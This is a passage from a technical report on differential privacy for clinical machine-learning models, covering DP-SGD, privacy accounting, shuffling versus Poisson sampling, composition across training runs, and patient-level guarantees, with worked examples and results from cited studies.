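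Most importantly for medicine, the definition applies to every possible pair of datasets that differ in one record, even if that record belongs to the only 61-year-old with a particular rare clotting disorder. The ceiling therefore holds for each record. In Knolle and colleagues' largest skin model, 1 in 10 photographs had an attack AUC of at least 0.95. If they had trained that model with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, no photograph could have had a true AUC above about 0.88, and with ε = 1 the ceiling would have been 0.58. The model would probably also have been worse at diagnosis.

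Finally, the guarantee survives post-processing, which means any computation on the model that does not go back to the original data. This is because the guarantee already limits every attack that someone with the model could carry out, including one that starts by compressing the model or combining its answers. A hospital can therefore publish a privately trained model, let others adapt it and answer unlimited queries with it without weakening the protection of the patients in its training data. That protection remains if another hospital fine-tunes the model on its own records, but it does not extend to the second hospital's patients unless the fine-tuning is private too.

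### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy does not hide facts about a population. The published cholesterol average is useful because it is close to the truth, and it would be nearly the same without any one patient. A model trained with differential privacy can still learn population patterns, such as a higher rate of lung disease among people with a certain job, and an insurer could hold that pattern against anyone who has the job.

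The guarantee covers only the output of the procedure. The original records remain on the hospital's servers, where a thief or a careless employee can expose them as easily as before.

The guarantee is weaker for information repeated across records. Suppose the notes of ten relatives all mention the same woman's Huntington's disease. Removing one relative's notes hardly changes what the model can learn about her, because the other nine remain. Dong and colleagues show that for a group of k records, the guarantee weakens from μ to kμ. With ε = 1, μ is 0.27 for one record and 2.7 for ten. At a false positive rate of 1%, an attack can then detect the whole group at most about 65% of the time, compared with 2% for a single record. A standard phrase in thousands of discharge summaries has almost no protection, which is usually harmless but would matter if a hospital had pasted a patient's name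 into a template.

A privacy guarantee for each record can leave a patient with several records less protected. Knolle and colleagues trained private versions of their models with this type of guarantee. At ε = 1, some patients still had a higher attack AUC than the limit for a single record. This is consistent with the guarantee, because those patients had contributed several records and the limit applied to each one separately. Knolle and colleagues conclude that fully protecting everyone requires a guarantee for each patient.

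### One guarantee, several kinds of attack

Patients and regulators often worry about privacy risks other than membership inference. According to SYNTHIA, guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization and the European Medicines Agency refer specifically to the risk of re-identification or inference. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) shows that the trade-off curve for membership attacks also limits all three of these risks.

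Their result starts from a baseline, the success rate of the best guess an attacker could make without the model. An attacker who examines a model trained without the patient's record can do no better than this, because that model contains nothing from the record. The baseline therefore plays the role of the false positive rate. Adding the record to the training data can raise the attacker's success only as far as the curve allows:

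success ≤ 1 − f(baseline)

Here f gives the lowest possible rate of missed members at each false positive rate. Suppose one field in a patient's record could hold any of 100 equally likely codes. An attacker without the model guesses the code correctly 1% of the time, and access to a DP-SGD model with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ can raise that to at most 26%. The same limit applies to singling out one person or reconstructing one image from 100 equally likely candidates. It holds even if the attacker knows every other record in the dataset.

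The limit is less reassuring when the guess is easier. With the same budget, an attacker with a baseline of 20% could reach about 80%, the largest increase the curve allows. Kulynych and colleagues recommend using this worst case for high-risk situations such as public model releases. They warn that an organisation could make a release look safer than it is by choosing an unrealistically low baseline.

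A high baseline accuracy can also mislead. If one person in 10,000 has a disease, an attacker who guesses "no disease" for everyone is right 99.99% of the time. Correctly identifying the person who has the disease would raise that accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so a small increase in overall accuracy doesn't mean that person's privacy is protected.

The more precise calculation lets developers add less noise for the same level of risk. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive. They allowed the model to raise an attacker's chance of reconstructing a record by at most 15 percentage points. An older method of calculating the risk required so much noise that the model was right only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Their method needed about 20% less noise for the same limit, and accuracy rose to 70%.

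### An apparent failure

One medical study seems to contradict this. In *Translating theory into practice*, Lucieri, Dengel and Ahmed (2023) reported that differential privacy sometimes made membership attacks more successful. They trained models to classify skin lesions and diabetic eye disease, with ε set at 5 or 10 for the private versions. Some of the models also gave concept-based explanations, which score an image for features a doctor would recognise, such as streaks or an unusual pigment network. In one set of tests, neural network attacks that used the models' predictions and explanations worked better against the private models than the ordinary ones, most clearly when the explanations were concept-based.

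In those tests, however, the members and non-members came from different collections. For the skin models, the members came from a large archive called ISIC and the non-members from a smaller dataset called Derm7pt. As with the heart recordings, an attacker could succeed just by recognising the collection. Lucieri and colleagues had also used Derm7pt to train the concept detectors and to give the private models extra pretraining, which may have made its images easier to recognise. When they took the non-members from held-out ISIC images instead, the simpler attacks all had an AUC below 0.60, and the neural-network attacks did little better than chance.

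So the study provides no evidence that an attack broke the guarantee, which concerns the difference between training with and without the same record. Lucieri and colleagues suggest that the attacks may have revealed subgroups of patients rather than individuals. This is still harmful if membership in a subgroup is sensitive, but the guarantee does not cover that harm.

They also blame the concept detectors, which they trained without noise. This is a weakness for the patients whose images trained the detectors. For the patients whose data trained the private model, adding a detector trained only on other people's images is post-processing, so it cannot weaken their protection. A hospital that built the detectors from the same patients' images would also need to train the detectors privately.

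### PAC privacy

PAC privacy, the main alternative definition, gives up some of this generality in return for less noise. Xiao and Devadas (2022) proposed it partly because the worst-case effect of one record on a complicated procedure is hard to calculate. DP-SGD avoids this problem by limiting each record's influence at every step and adding noise scaled to that limit, which reduces accuracy.

PAC (probably approximately correct) privacy is defined by how hard it is to infer something about data drawn from a known random process. The developer draws many datasets from that process, runs the procedure on each and measures how much the output varies. If the output hardly changes, the developer needs to add little noise. The noise limits the mutual information between the data and the output, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, and this limits the success of any inference.

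Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026) applied PAC privacy to a model that users can query but not download in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*. They added noise to the model's predictions, which vary much less between training sets than its weights do. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, the model was 87.79% accurate. After a million queries, an attacker's chance of correctly guessing a record's membership was still at most 51.08%, compared with 50% for random guessing. A differentially private model would need an ε of about 0.04 to guarantee the same limit, far below the values most developers use.

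That comparison somewhat favors PAC privacy, because its guarantee depends on assumptions that differential privacy doesn't need. Zhu and colleagues assume that each record had a 50% chance of being in the training data, and that the attacker can learn which records were chosen only from the model's answers. So a hospital would have to leave out a random half of its candidate records and keep the selection secret. If an attacker already knew many of the patients who were included, the hospital would have to recalculate the limit. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) describes the same tradeoff, in which less noise is needed but the guarantee depends on assumptions about where the data came from.

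Setting the noise for each answer would also take a lot of computation for a large clinical model, because the provider has to compute what models trained on different selections of the data would have answered. The original weights have to stay secret as well. Zhu and colleagues address this by using the protected predictions to label public images, then training a new model on them that anyone can download. Their new model reached 91.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it relied on 210,000 labels for public photographs. Hospitals have few public collections of that size that resemble their own patients' records. The experiments also covered only classification, whereas many clinical foundation models generate text or forecast how a patient's history will continue.

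## How does DP-SGD train a model, and why does its noise weigh more on large models?

DP-SGD limits how much any one record can change a model at each training step, then adds enough random noise to hide a change of that size. It adds noise to every parameter that training adjusts, so a large model receives far more noise in total than a small one, while the signal from the patients' data stays about the same size. The noise usually harms large models less than this comparison suggests, especially when they start from good pretrained weights.

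### One step of training

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The gradient for one patient's record is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that measure how quickly the model's error on that record would rise if that parameter increased. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) averages the gradients of a small batch of records and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) adapted each step as follows.

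1. Draw a random batch. Each of the N records enters it with the same small probability q, so a batch contains B = qN records on average.
2. Calculate a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. Measure each gradient's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Shrink any gradient longer than a chosen limit C until its length is exactly C, and leave shorter ones alone. This is clipping.
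4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC to every entry of the sum.
5. Divide by B and move the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction.

Clipping serves the same purpose as the limits on each cholesterol reading in the hospital example. The developer sets the noise multiplier, σ, before training.

Take a model with only two parameters, a batch of three patients and C = 1.

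| Patient | Gradient | Length | Clipped gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.63 | (0.6, 0.2) |
| Second | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.50 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Third | (−3, 4) | 5.00 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Sum | (−2.1, 4.6) | | (0.3, 1.4) |

The third patient's gradient is five times the clipping limit, so clipping divides it by five. With σ = 1, the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 1. If the two noise draws are 0.9 and −0.5, the sum becomes (1.2, 0.9), and dividing by three gives (0.4, 0.3). The learning rate, which sets the size of the step, is 0.1, so the first parameter falls by 0.04 and the second by 0.03.

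### Clipping biases the update and noise blurs it

Without clipping, the average gradient would have been (−0.7, 1.53). Clipping alone changes it to (0.1, 0.47), so the first parameter moves in the opposite direction even before DP-SGD adds noise. The third patient had outweighed the other two, and clipping removes that kind of influence. This protects the patient, but the model also learns less from an unusual case.

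Clipping shrinks the same patient's gradient every time, so repeating the step does not remove the bias. The noise points in a new random direction at each step, so it partly cancels out over many steps.

Zhang (2026), in *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?*, analyses the bias from clipping and the noise separately. The length of the bias is at most the average amount by which the gradients exceed C. In the example, one gradient in three exceeds C by 4, so the limit is about 1.33, and the actual bias reaches it. The noise has a typical length of 0.47, so clipping does more harm in this step. In Zhang's analysis, taking more and smaller steps reduces the effect of the noise, but the bias can leave an error that no amount of training removes. Under a fixed privacy budget, however, extra steps usually require more noise in each one.

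Raising C reduces the bias but increases the noise in proportion. According to *PLRV-O* (2025), a C of about 0.1 is often enough for fine-tuning large models, while training usually needs a higher value. A low C doesn't help by itself, because it shrinks the clipped gradients along with the noise.

### Why the noise grows with the model

After dividing by B, the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of σC/B. By Pythagoras's theorem, the noise across all d entries has a typical length of about σC√d/B. The averaged gradient is at most about C long, however many parameters the model has. With σ = C = 1 and B = 1,000, the lengths compare as follows.

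| Parameters in training | Typical length of the noise | Maximum length of the averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.53 million (a small add-on to a frozen model) | 0.7 | 1 |
| 49.5 million (a chest X-ray classifier) | 7 | 1 |
| 1 billion (a small language model) | 32 | 1 |

Older theory also suggested that privacy reduces accuracy more in larger models. For a broad class of simpler, convex problems, the extra error due to privacy grows in the worst case with √d/(εn), where n is the number of records. A model with four times as many parameters would then need twice as many records to keep the same accuracy.

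But comparing the noise's length with the gradient's overstates the harm, because the noise spreads evenly over all directions. Along any single direction, including the gradient's, its standard deviation is still only 0.001 in this example. The model therefore makes nearly the intended progress while drifting slightly in millions of other directions. The harm from this drift depends on how sensitive the model's error is to it. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026) treats noise that overwhelms the gradient as inevitable in large models, but points out that such models can still learn something useful.

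Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, tested how many gradient directions carry useful signal. They fine-tuned a language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative with ε = 8, training about 7 million of its parameters. Its accuracy was about 90%, compared with 92% without privacy. They then collected the gradients from 2,000 steps, found the 100 directions accounting for most of their variation, and repeated the private training with the gradients confined to those directions. Accuracy recovered to its original level, even though the noise still went into all 7 million parameters.

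This analysis did not provide a usable method, because finding the 100 directions required gradients without noise. It also covered only one model and one easy task. But it explains how private fine-tuning can work when the noise vector is much longer than the gradient, and why the √d in the older theory is too pessimistic for problems of this kind.

### Starting closer and training less

Pretrained weights help because the model already has most of the features it needs, and fine-tuning only has to adjust them in a few directions. A randomly initialised model has to learn those features through the noise. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) expected the noise to reduce a model's performance more when the model had more left to learn. Their chest X-ray results fit this. At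 ε ≤ 1, average AUROC fell by 5.1 percentage points for a model pretrained on other chest X-rays and by 17.8 for one pretrained on labelled everyday photographs.

Developers can also train fewer parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small adapter beside them. A 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix has a million entries. LoRA might instead train one matrix of 1,000 by 4 and another of 4 by 1,000, and add their product to the frozen matrix. That leaves 8,000 parameters to train, so the noise vector is about 11 times shorter.

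If drift in the unused directions were harmless, LoRA would gain little accuracy from this. Li and colleagues offer their result as a reason why training all the weights need not be much worse. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *DP-SelFT* that large pretrained models can be surprisingly fragile, and that small random changes may damage what the models learned in pretraining. They report that LoRA improves private fine-tuning but leaves a substantial gap between it and ordinary fine-tuning.

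Their own method also chooses which layers to train. It uses part of the privacy budget to create synthetic training text. It then trains different sets of layers on that text, under the most damaging disturbance of the same size as the planned noise, and keeps the set that performs best. At ε = 5, this raised the average accuracy of a 350-million-parameter language model on four standard language tasks from 64.99% to 67.34%. The gain is modest, and none of the tasks was medical.

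Zhang applies the same idea to individual parameters, for hospitals that have no suitable pretrained model. The method starts with a short run of ordinary DP-SGD and ranks the parameters by the size of their noisy gradients. It then freezes the low-ranking ones, so they receive no updates or noise for the rest of training. The ranking uses no additional privacy budget because it is post-processing, but the initial run uses part of the budget.

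On CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, training all parameters gave 60.80% accuracy, while training only a chosen subset after a warm-up gave 71.05%. Choosing the subset at random after the same warm-up gave 69.67%, so most of the gain came from training fewer parameters rather than from choosing them well.

Zhang also trained a model from scratch to detect diabetic eye disease in EyePACS, a collection of retinal photographs, at ε = 8.

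| Training | AUROC | Share of diseased eyes found | Share of healthy eyes cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without privacy | 0.713 | 61% | 66% |
| DP-SGD, all parameters | 0.614 | 4% | 99% |
| DP-SGD, random subset | 0.668 | 46% | 76% |
| DP-SGD, ranked subset | 0.682 | 52% | 74% |

When all parameters were trained, the model classified almost every eye as healthy. This was partly because of the fixed decision threshold, since an AUROC of 0.614 means the model still ranked eyes better than chance. Even the version trained without privacy was a weak classifier, so the table is better evidence of the noise's effect than of how much performance a good screening model would lose.

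Under Zhang's rule, freezing parameters helps when the squared length of the gradient it discards is smaller than that of the noise it avoids. For the 49.5-million-parameter model above, freezing 90% of the parameters avoids about 45 units of squared noise and discards at most 1 unit of squared gradient. Freezing every parameter would also satisfy the rule, but the model would learn nothing. The rule covers a single step, and developers can't use it to determine how many parameters to train.

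### How random sampling saves privacy

Random batches make each step more private, because an attacker doesn't know which records were in the batch. Suppose a step has an ε of 1 for the records in it, with δ = 0. If each record enters with probability q, the guarantee for the whole dataset improves to

ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

With q = 1%, that is about 0.017. But training takes many steps, and simply adding 0.017 for each of 10,000 steps would give an ε of about 170.

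A privacy accountant is software that calculates a tighter total. It works with the privacy loss, the logarithm of how many times more likely a noisy result is with the record than without it. Because of the noise, some steps make the record's presence look more likely and others less likely, so the losses partly cancel, which simple addition ignores.

Abadi and colleagues introduced the moments accountant, which bounds the average of e^(λ × privacy loss) for a range of values of λ. The accountant adds the logarithms of these bounds across training steps and converts the totals into an ε for the chosen δ. For 10,000 steps with q = 1%, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gave an ε of 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier theorem.

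Later accountants are tighter still. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a Rényi accountant, a close relative of the moments accountant, gives an upper bound of 3.43 on ε. In the same example, an accountant that tracks the full distribution of the privacy loss shows that ε is below 1.96. Two papers can therefore report different values of ε for identical training. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 medical studies that used DP-SGD. Fourteen used a Rényi accountant, and the review found no information about the accountant for eight others.

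Abadi and colleagues also proved that a σ proportional to q√(T · log(1/δ))/ε is enough for T steps, within a certain range of ε. Since q = B/N, the noise in each entry of the averaged gradient is then proportional to

C√(T · log(1/δ)) / (εN)

Batch size does not appear in the formula because its two effects cancel. A larger batch dilutes the noise, but it also includes each patient more often, which calls for a larger σ. Large batches still help because the developer can take fewer steps. With a fixed number of passes over the data, a batch four times as large needs a quarter of the steps and half the noise in each. Halving the number of patients doubles the noise, which is why small hospitals struggle.

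### The shuffling gap

These calculations assume that each record enters each batch independently (Poisson sampling), so a record may appear twice in one pass over the data, or not at all. Most training software instead shuffles the records and cuts the list into equal batches, so each record appears exactly once per pass. Abadi and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that batches are shuffled in practice and that they assumed independent sampling to simplify the analysis. Many developers have since shuffled their data but reported the ε for Poisson sampling.

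Chua and colleagues showed that the difference between Poisson sampling and shuffling can be large. For a single pass of 10,000 steps with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the true ε was below 1.96 with Poisson sampling but above 10.99 with shuffling. Shuffling was hardly better here than processing the records in a fixed order, which gives an ε of about 11. It is weaker than Poisson sampling partly because the batches without a patient's record help to reveal which batch contains it.

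An ε of 1.96 would mean that an attacker can identify at most about 7% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. If training processes the data in a fixed order, the same amount of noise guarantees a limit of only 37%.

The analysis assumes that the attacker has the noisy result of every step, whereas a hospital normally releases only the finished model. But *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that, with Poisson sampling, keeping the intermediate steps secret does not improve the guarantee in general. The paper also extends the shuffling result to training with several passes.

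Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured the leakage by attacking models trained with shuffling. For a small image classifier with a stated ε of 1, the attacks showed a true ε of at least 3.46 with batches of 100. With batches of 1,000, they showed only that it was at least 0.96, which is consistent with the stated value. Across the experiments, the leakage reached four times the stated ε, mostly with small batches and powerful attackers. This is relevant to clinics with few patients, which are more likely to use small batches.

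Poisson sampling is awkward for large datasets because it needs random access to records that may not fit in memory, and its batches vary in size, which slows down software built for fixed ones. Chua and colleagues solved this by preparing the batches in parallel on many machines, padding small batches with blank records and trimming the rare oversized ones, with a small correction to the privacy calculation. For the same σ, the models were about as accurate as those trained with shuffling. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD*, proposed assigning each record to a random batch, which is almost as easy to program as shuffling. In practical settings, its privacy was similar to or better than that of Poisson sampling.

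Despite these solutions, many large-scale implementations still form batches by shuffling, according to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026). A hospital that buys a privately trained model should ask how the developer formed the batches and whether the privacy accounting matches that method.

### Memory and time

Ordinary training needs only the sum of a batch's gradients, which the software can calculate without storing each one, but clipping requires the length of each example's gradient. At four bytes per number, one gradient for a model with 49.5 million parameters takes about 200 megabytes, so storing the gradients for a batch of 1,000 examples would take about 200 gigabytes. For an adapter with 0.53 million parameters, the same batch needs about 2 gigabytes, which is another reason to use LoRA.

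Abadi and colleagues reduced memory use by processing a large batch in small pieces and adding the noise once at the end, but this loses some of the speed of processing many records at once. *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* (2020) describes a faster method that calculates the length of each record's gradient without storing the full gradient, then makes a second pass through the network to get the clipped sum.

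Developers also have to find a good learning rate, clipping limit and batch size, usually by training the model many times. To save computation, *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* proposes finding the best learning rate on a small model and rescaling it, layer by layer, for the large one. Trial runs on patients' records add to the total privacy loss, even if the developer throws the resulting models away.

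## How does the privacy loss add up across a patient's records and a hospital's models?

A published ε usually describes the privacy loss for one record in one training run. A patient's total privacy loss depends on all the records the patient contributed and all the runs that used them. Across all of these, a published ε of 1 or 2 can add up to a total that barely limits an attacker.

### Adding up several runs

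Composition is the rule for adding up privacy losses. If one run can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of e^ε₁ and a second run by e^ε₂, the two together can change it by at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂). The ε values therefore add up in basic composition, as do the δ values. This holds even when the second run builds on the first, as when fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights.

As with the steps of a single run, the losses from several runs partly cancel, and advanced composition allows for this. For k runs with the same ε and δ, the total ε is at most

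ε√(2k · ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

with a total δ of kδ + δ′, where δ′ is an extra allowance that the developer chooses. For 100 runs at ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁵, this gives about 5.9 instead of 10. It helps only when each loss is small. For 20 runs at ε = 1, it gives about 56, which is worse than the 20 from simple addition.

Gaussian noise allows a better calculation of the total privacy loss. Dong and colleagues proved that the μ values of separate runs combine to give a total of √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …). Two runs with μ = 0.5 each give a total of about 0.71.

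### One hospital's running total

Suppose a hospital trains a clinical foundation model on its records. It pretrains the model with ε = 4, makes 20 short trial runs at ε = 1 to find good settings, and fine-tunes the model for one task with ε = 2. A year later it repeats the pretraining and fine-tuning with new patients added. It then trains a separate model with ε = 4 for a research partner. Every run has δ = 10⁻⁵.

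The table shows the total privacy loss for a patient whose one record the hospital used in every run. Each total combines the μ values given earlier for these budgets and is converted back to an ε at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Step | Total ε, simple addition | Total ε, Gaussian calculation | Highest TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4 | 4.0 | 8% |
| 20 trial runs | 24 | 7.2 | 21% |
| Fine-tuning | 26 | 7.6 | 23% |
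| Retraining a year later | 32 | 9.5 | 34% |
| Second model for a partner | 36 | 10.8 | 42% |

The Gaussian total is less than a third of the simple sum but still more than five times the ε = 2 that the hospital might publish for its fine-tuned model. The trial runs added more to this patient's privacy loss than any other step, even though the hospital never released the models they produced. A patient who first arrived in the second year has a lower total, about 6.5.

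The hospital could reduce these totals by using different patients for different steps. Fine-tuning adds no privacy loss for someone whose record is only in the pretraining data. The partner could also adapt the first model to its own patients instead of asking for a new one. For the first hospital's patients, that would be post-processing, so it would not add to their privacy loss.

### What published budgets leave out

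Researchers have acknowledged for years that reported privacy guarantees can leave out the privacy loss from hyperparameter search. In *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2020), Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues trained private models on intensive care records and chest X-rays, and noted that their reported privacy loss was an underestimate for this reason.

Leaving trial runs out of the accounting can omit a large formal privacy loss. For the private models in the *Nature* audit, Knolle and colleagues chose the training settings with 20 trial runs at ε = 100, then used the same settings for much stricter budgets. If a hospital did this with its own patients and counted the trials, they would add far more to the total ε than a final run at ε = 1. The practical leak from the trials is probably small, because choosing one of 20 settings can reveal little more than four bits of information about the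 whole dataset, but the final run's ε does not cover it.

Another way to search loses less privacy and still has a formal guarantee. In the method from *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021), the developer draws the number of trials at random, picks each trial's settings at random, and releases only the best result. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) works through a search that runs 100 trials on average and has a total ε of 2.42 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Under ordinary composition, 100 trials would multiply the μ of a single run by 10.

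But the number of trials varies widely. In that example, the most likely number is one, with a probability of 15%, and there is a 60% chance of fewer than 50. A hospital could easily end up with poor settings, and searching again would add to the privacy loss.

Developers can also undercount privacy loss by counting only the training up to the version of the model they keep. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues kept the version of each chest X-ray model that did best on validation data, which was often not the last one. At ε ≤ 1, their best-performing type of model had used only two thirds of its privacy budget on average by that point. They still count the whole run's budget for each model they kept, because they chose the version after training had ended.

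Privacy accounting often omits pretraining too. According to Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, private fine-tuning conventionally treats the pretraining data as public, which is hard to defend when that data consists of patients' X-rays. They pretrained one model privately on MIMIC-CXR with ε = 7.93 and fine-tuned it on X-rays from other institutions with separate budgets. Those budgets don't need to be added together for a patient who appears in only one of the datasets. But if a hospital pretrains without differential privacy and then fine-tunes privately on the same patients, those patients have no overall guarantee.

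The privacy loss reported in a paper about one model would not normally include next year's retraining or a second model trained for a partner. Only the hospital can track the total across models, and it would need to do so for each patient.

### One record or one patient

Even if a hospital counts every training run, it can underestimate a patient's privacy loss when the guarantee covers only one record. The guarantee limits how much the result can change when one unit of data, called the unit of privacy, is added to or removed from the training set. That unit is one X-ray in Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' study and one image or electrocardiogram in the private part of the *Nature* audit.

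A guarantee for one record implies a weaker one for a patient with k records, which is called group privacy. Removing the first record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, removing the second changes it by at most e^ε again, and so on. After k removals, the factor is e^(kε). Each removal also adds a δ, which the later factors multiply, so the total allowance is

δ(1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε)) = δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

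The mammography dataset EMBED has about 18.5 images per woman. For a woman with 18 images and a record-level ε of 1, the factor is e^18, or about 66 million. With δ = 10⁻⁵ per image, the total allowance is about 380. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so with an allowance above 1 this version of the guarantee provides no protection.

The Gaussian calculation gives a tighter bound but leads to the same conclusion. It multiplies μ by the number of records, so for 18 images μ rises from 0.27 to about 4.9, which corresponds to an ε of about 32. The next table applies this calculation to five of the datasets in the *Nature* audit, for a patient with the average number of records and a record-level ε of 1.

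| Dataset | Records per patient | Highest attack AUC | Highest TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL (electrocardiograms) | 1.2 | 0.59 | 2% |
| MIMIC-IV-ED (emergency visits) | 2.1 | 0.65 | 4% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 3.5 | 0.75 | 8% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 5.8 | 0.86 | 22% |
| EMBED (mammograms) | 18.5 | above 0.99 | over 99% |

An attack on a single record can reach an AUC of at most 0.58. The same published ε therefore gives the average patient in PTB-XL a strong guarantee but gives the average woman in EMBED no useful guarantee. To give a woman with 18 mammograms a patient-level ε of 1 in this way, the hospital would need a μ of 0.015 for each image.

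Better accounting will not close this gap. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact calculation for DP-SGD in which ε grows almost in proportion to the number of records per person, whereas older general-purpose formulas made it grow exponentially. The paper also proves that no calculation can give a smaller ε in the worst case, when all of a person's records push the model in the same direction. Repeated mammograms of one woman may come fairly close to this worst case.

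### The private models in the *Nature* audit

These are limits on what an attack could achieve, and actual attacks may achieve much less. Knolle and colleagues tested this by retraining their small EMBED and PTB-XL models with record-level protection at several values of ε. Attacks were less successful at lower ε. In most settings, no patient's score exceeded the limit for a single record, even though many patients had contributed several records.

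The attack exceeded the limit only at ε = 1, and only for some patients, which is why Knolle and colleagues call for patient-level guarantees. Group effects should appear first at this small budget, because at larger budgets the limit is far above what the attack achieves on most patients.

Some of the excess may be due to chance. The limit at ε = 1 is about 0.58, and a woman with 18 mammograms might score 0.57 by chance, so only scores well above the limit are good evidence of a leak. But the case for patient-level protection doesn't depend on those scores, because the record-level guarantee isn't meant to cover 18 images together.

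### Training with a guarantee for each patient

Developers can define the guarantee at the patient level from the start. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of DP-SGD that provides this guarantee when the users are patients.

1. Draw a random batch of patients instead of a random batch of records.
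2. For each patient in the batch, pick up to k records and average their gradients.
3. Clip each patient's average gradient to length C.
4. Add up the clipped averages, add Gaussian noise, divide by the number of patients and update the model.

A woman with 18 mammograms can now change the sum by at most C, the same as a woman with one. In record-level training, she could change it by up to 18C if all her images were in the same batch. The same privacy accounting applies, with each patient counted as one record.

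The simpler alternative is for the hospital to keep at most k records for each patient, discard the rest and run ordinary DP-SGD with enough extra noise to protect a group of k records. This needs few changes to existing software, but the model never trains on the discarded records.

Either method requires knowing which records belong to the same person. VinDr-CXR, one of the X-ray datasets that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used, has no patient identifiers, so training on it with a patient-level guarantee requires assuming a maximum number of images per patient. A hospital that de-identifies its data should therefore keep a random code for each patient. A patient-level guarantee is easier to provide for models that learn from coded histories if each patient's whole history is a single training example, because the record and the patient are then the same unit.

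### What the stronger guarantee costs

The noise in each averaged gradient is inversely proportional to the number of units in the dataset. In EMBED, moving from record-level to patient-level protection therefore makes the noise about 18.5 times as large if ε, the clipping limit and the number of steps stay the same.

Averaging each patient's gradients can recover part of this. If a patient's 18 gradients point in very different directions, their average can be about √18, or 4.2, times shorter than each one. The developer can then lower the clipping limit by that much, and the noise is only about four times as large as before. If the images are nearly identical, the average is about as long as a single gradient, so the limit can't be lowered. Charles and colleagues found the same pattern in their tests, where sampling whole users generally worked better than capping the dataset when each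 user had varied examples.

Most of the evidence on how much the noise worsens a model's predictions comes from language models trained on ordinary text. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on about 240,000 emails from the energy company Enron, with a privacy guarantee for each sender. Senders had written 13 of the emails on average, with a median of 2 and a maximum of 5,049. The table gives the model's perplexity on unseen emails. A perplexity of 30 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely ones, so lower is better.

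| ε for each sender | Capped dataset | Sampling whole senders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 |
| 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 |
| 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 |
| No privacy, 10 emails per sender | 19.53 | 18.64 |

The two methods differ from each other far less than either differs from training without privacy. That larger gap includes both the performance lost to ordinary DP-SGD and the further loss from protecting all of a sender's emails.

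The best cap depends on the privacy budget. At ε = 1, a cap of 5 randomly chosen emails per sender worked better than 2 or 10, but at ε = 8, a cap of 10 worked best. A higher cap provides more varied text but requires more noise. Charles and colleagues found that the median number of examples per user was a good cap in their tests. At a hospital, that cap would discard records mainly from the patients who have used the hospital most, who are often chronically ill.

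Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, describe the default cap on each user's data as one that every user already satisfies. They warn that if some users contribute a lot of data, the developer must then add a lot of noise to protect them. The same would apply to a hospital where a few patients have hundreds of records.

User-level training can still be worthwhile. Charles and colleagues fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on posts by 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow, and on news articles from 8,759 websites, treating each website as a user. At every budget they tested, both methods predicted the new text better than the model did before fine-tuning.

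The news result is less encouraging for small hospitals. The dataset had so few websites that the privacy calculation assumed ten times as many. The accounting also assumed Poisson sampling, although the training shuffled the data. Charles and colleagues accept this mismatch for comparing methods but not for reporting guarantees on sensitive data.

Theory suggests that developers could add less noise when different users' gradients are similar. Chua and colleagues checked one such method and found that it would usually help only if the distance between gradients was within about a tenth of the clipping limit. In their data, the typical distance was about equal to the limit. Gradients from patients with different diseases are unlikely to be closer than that.

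### Patients with records in several hospitals

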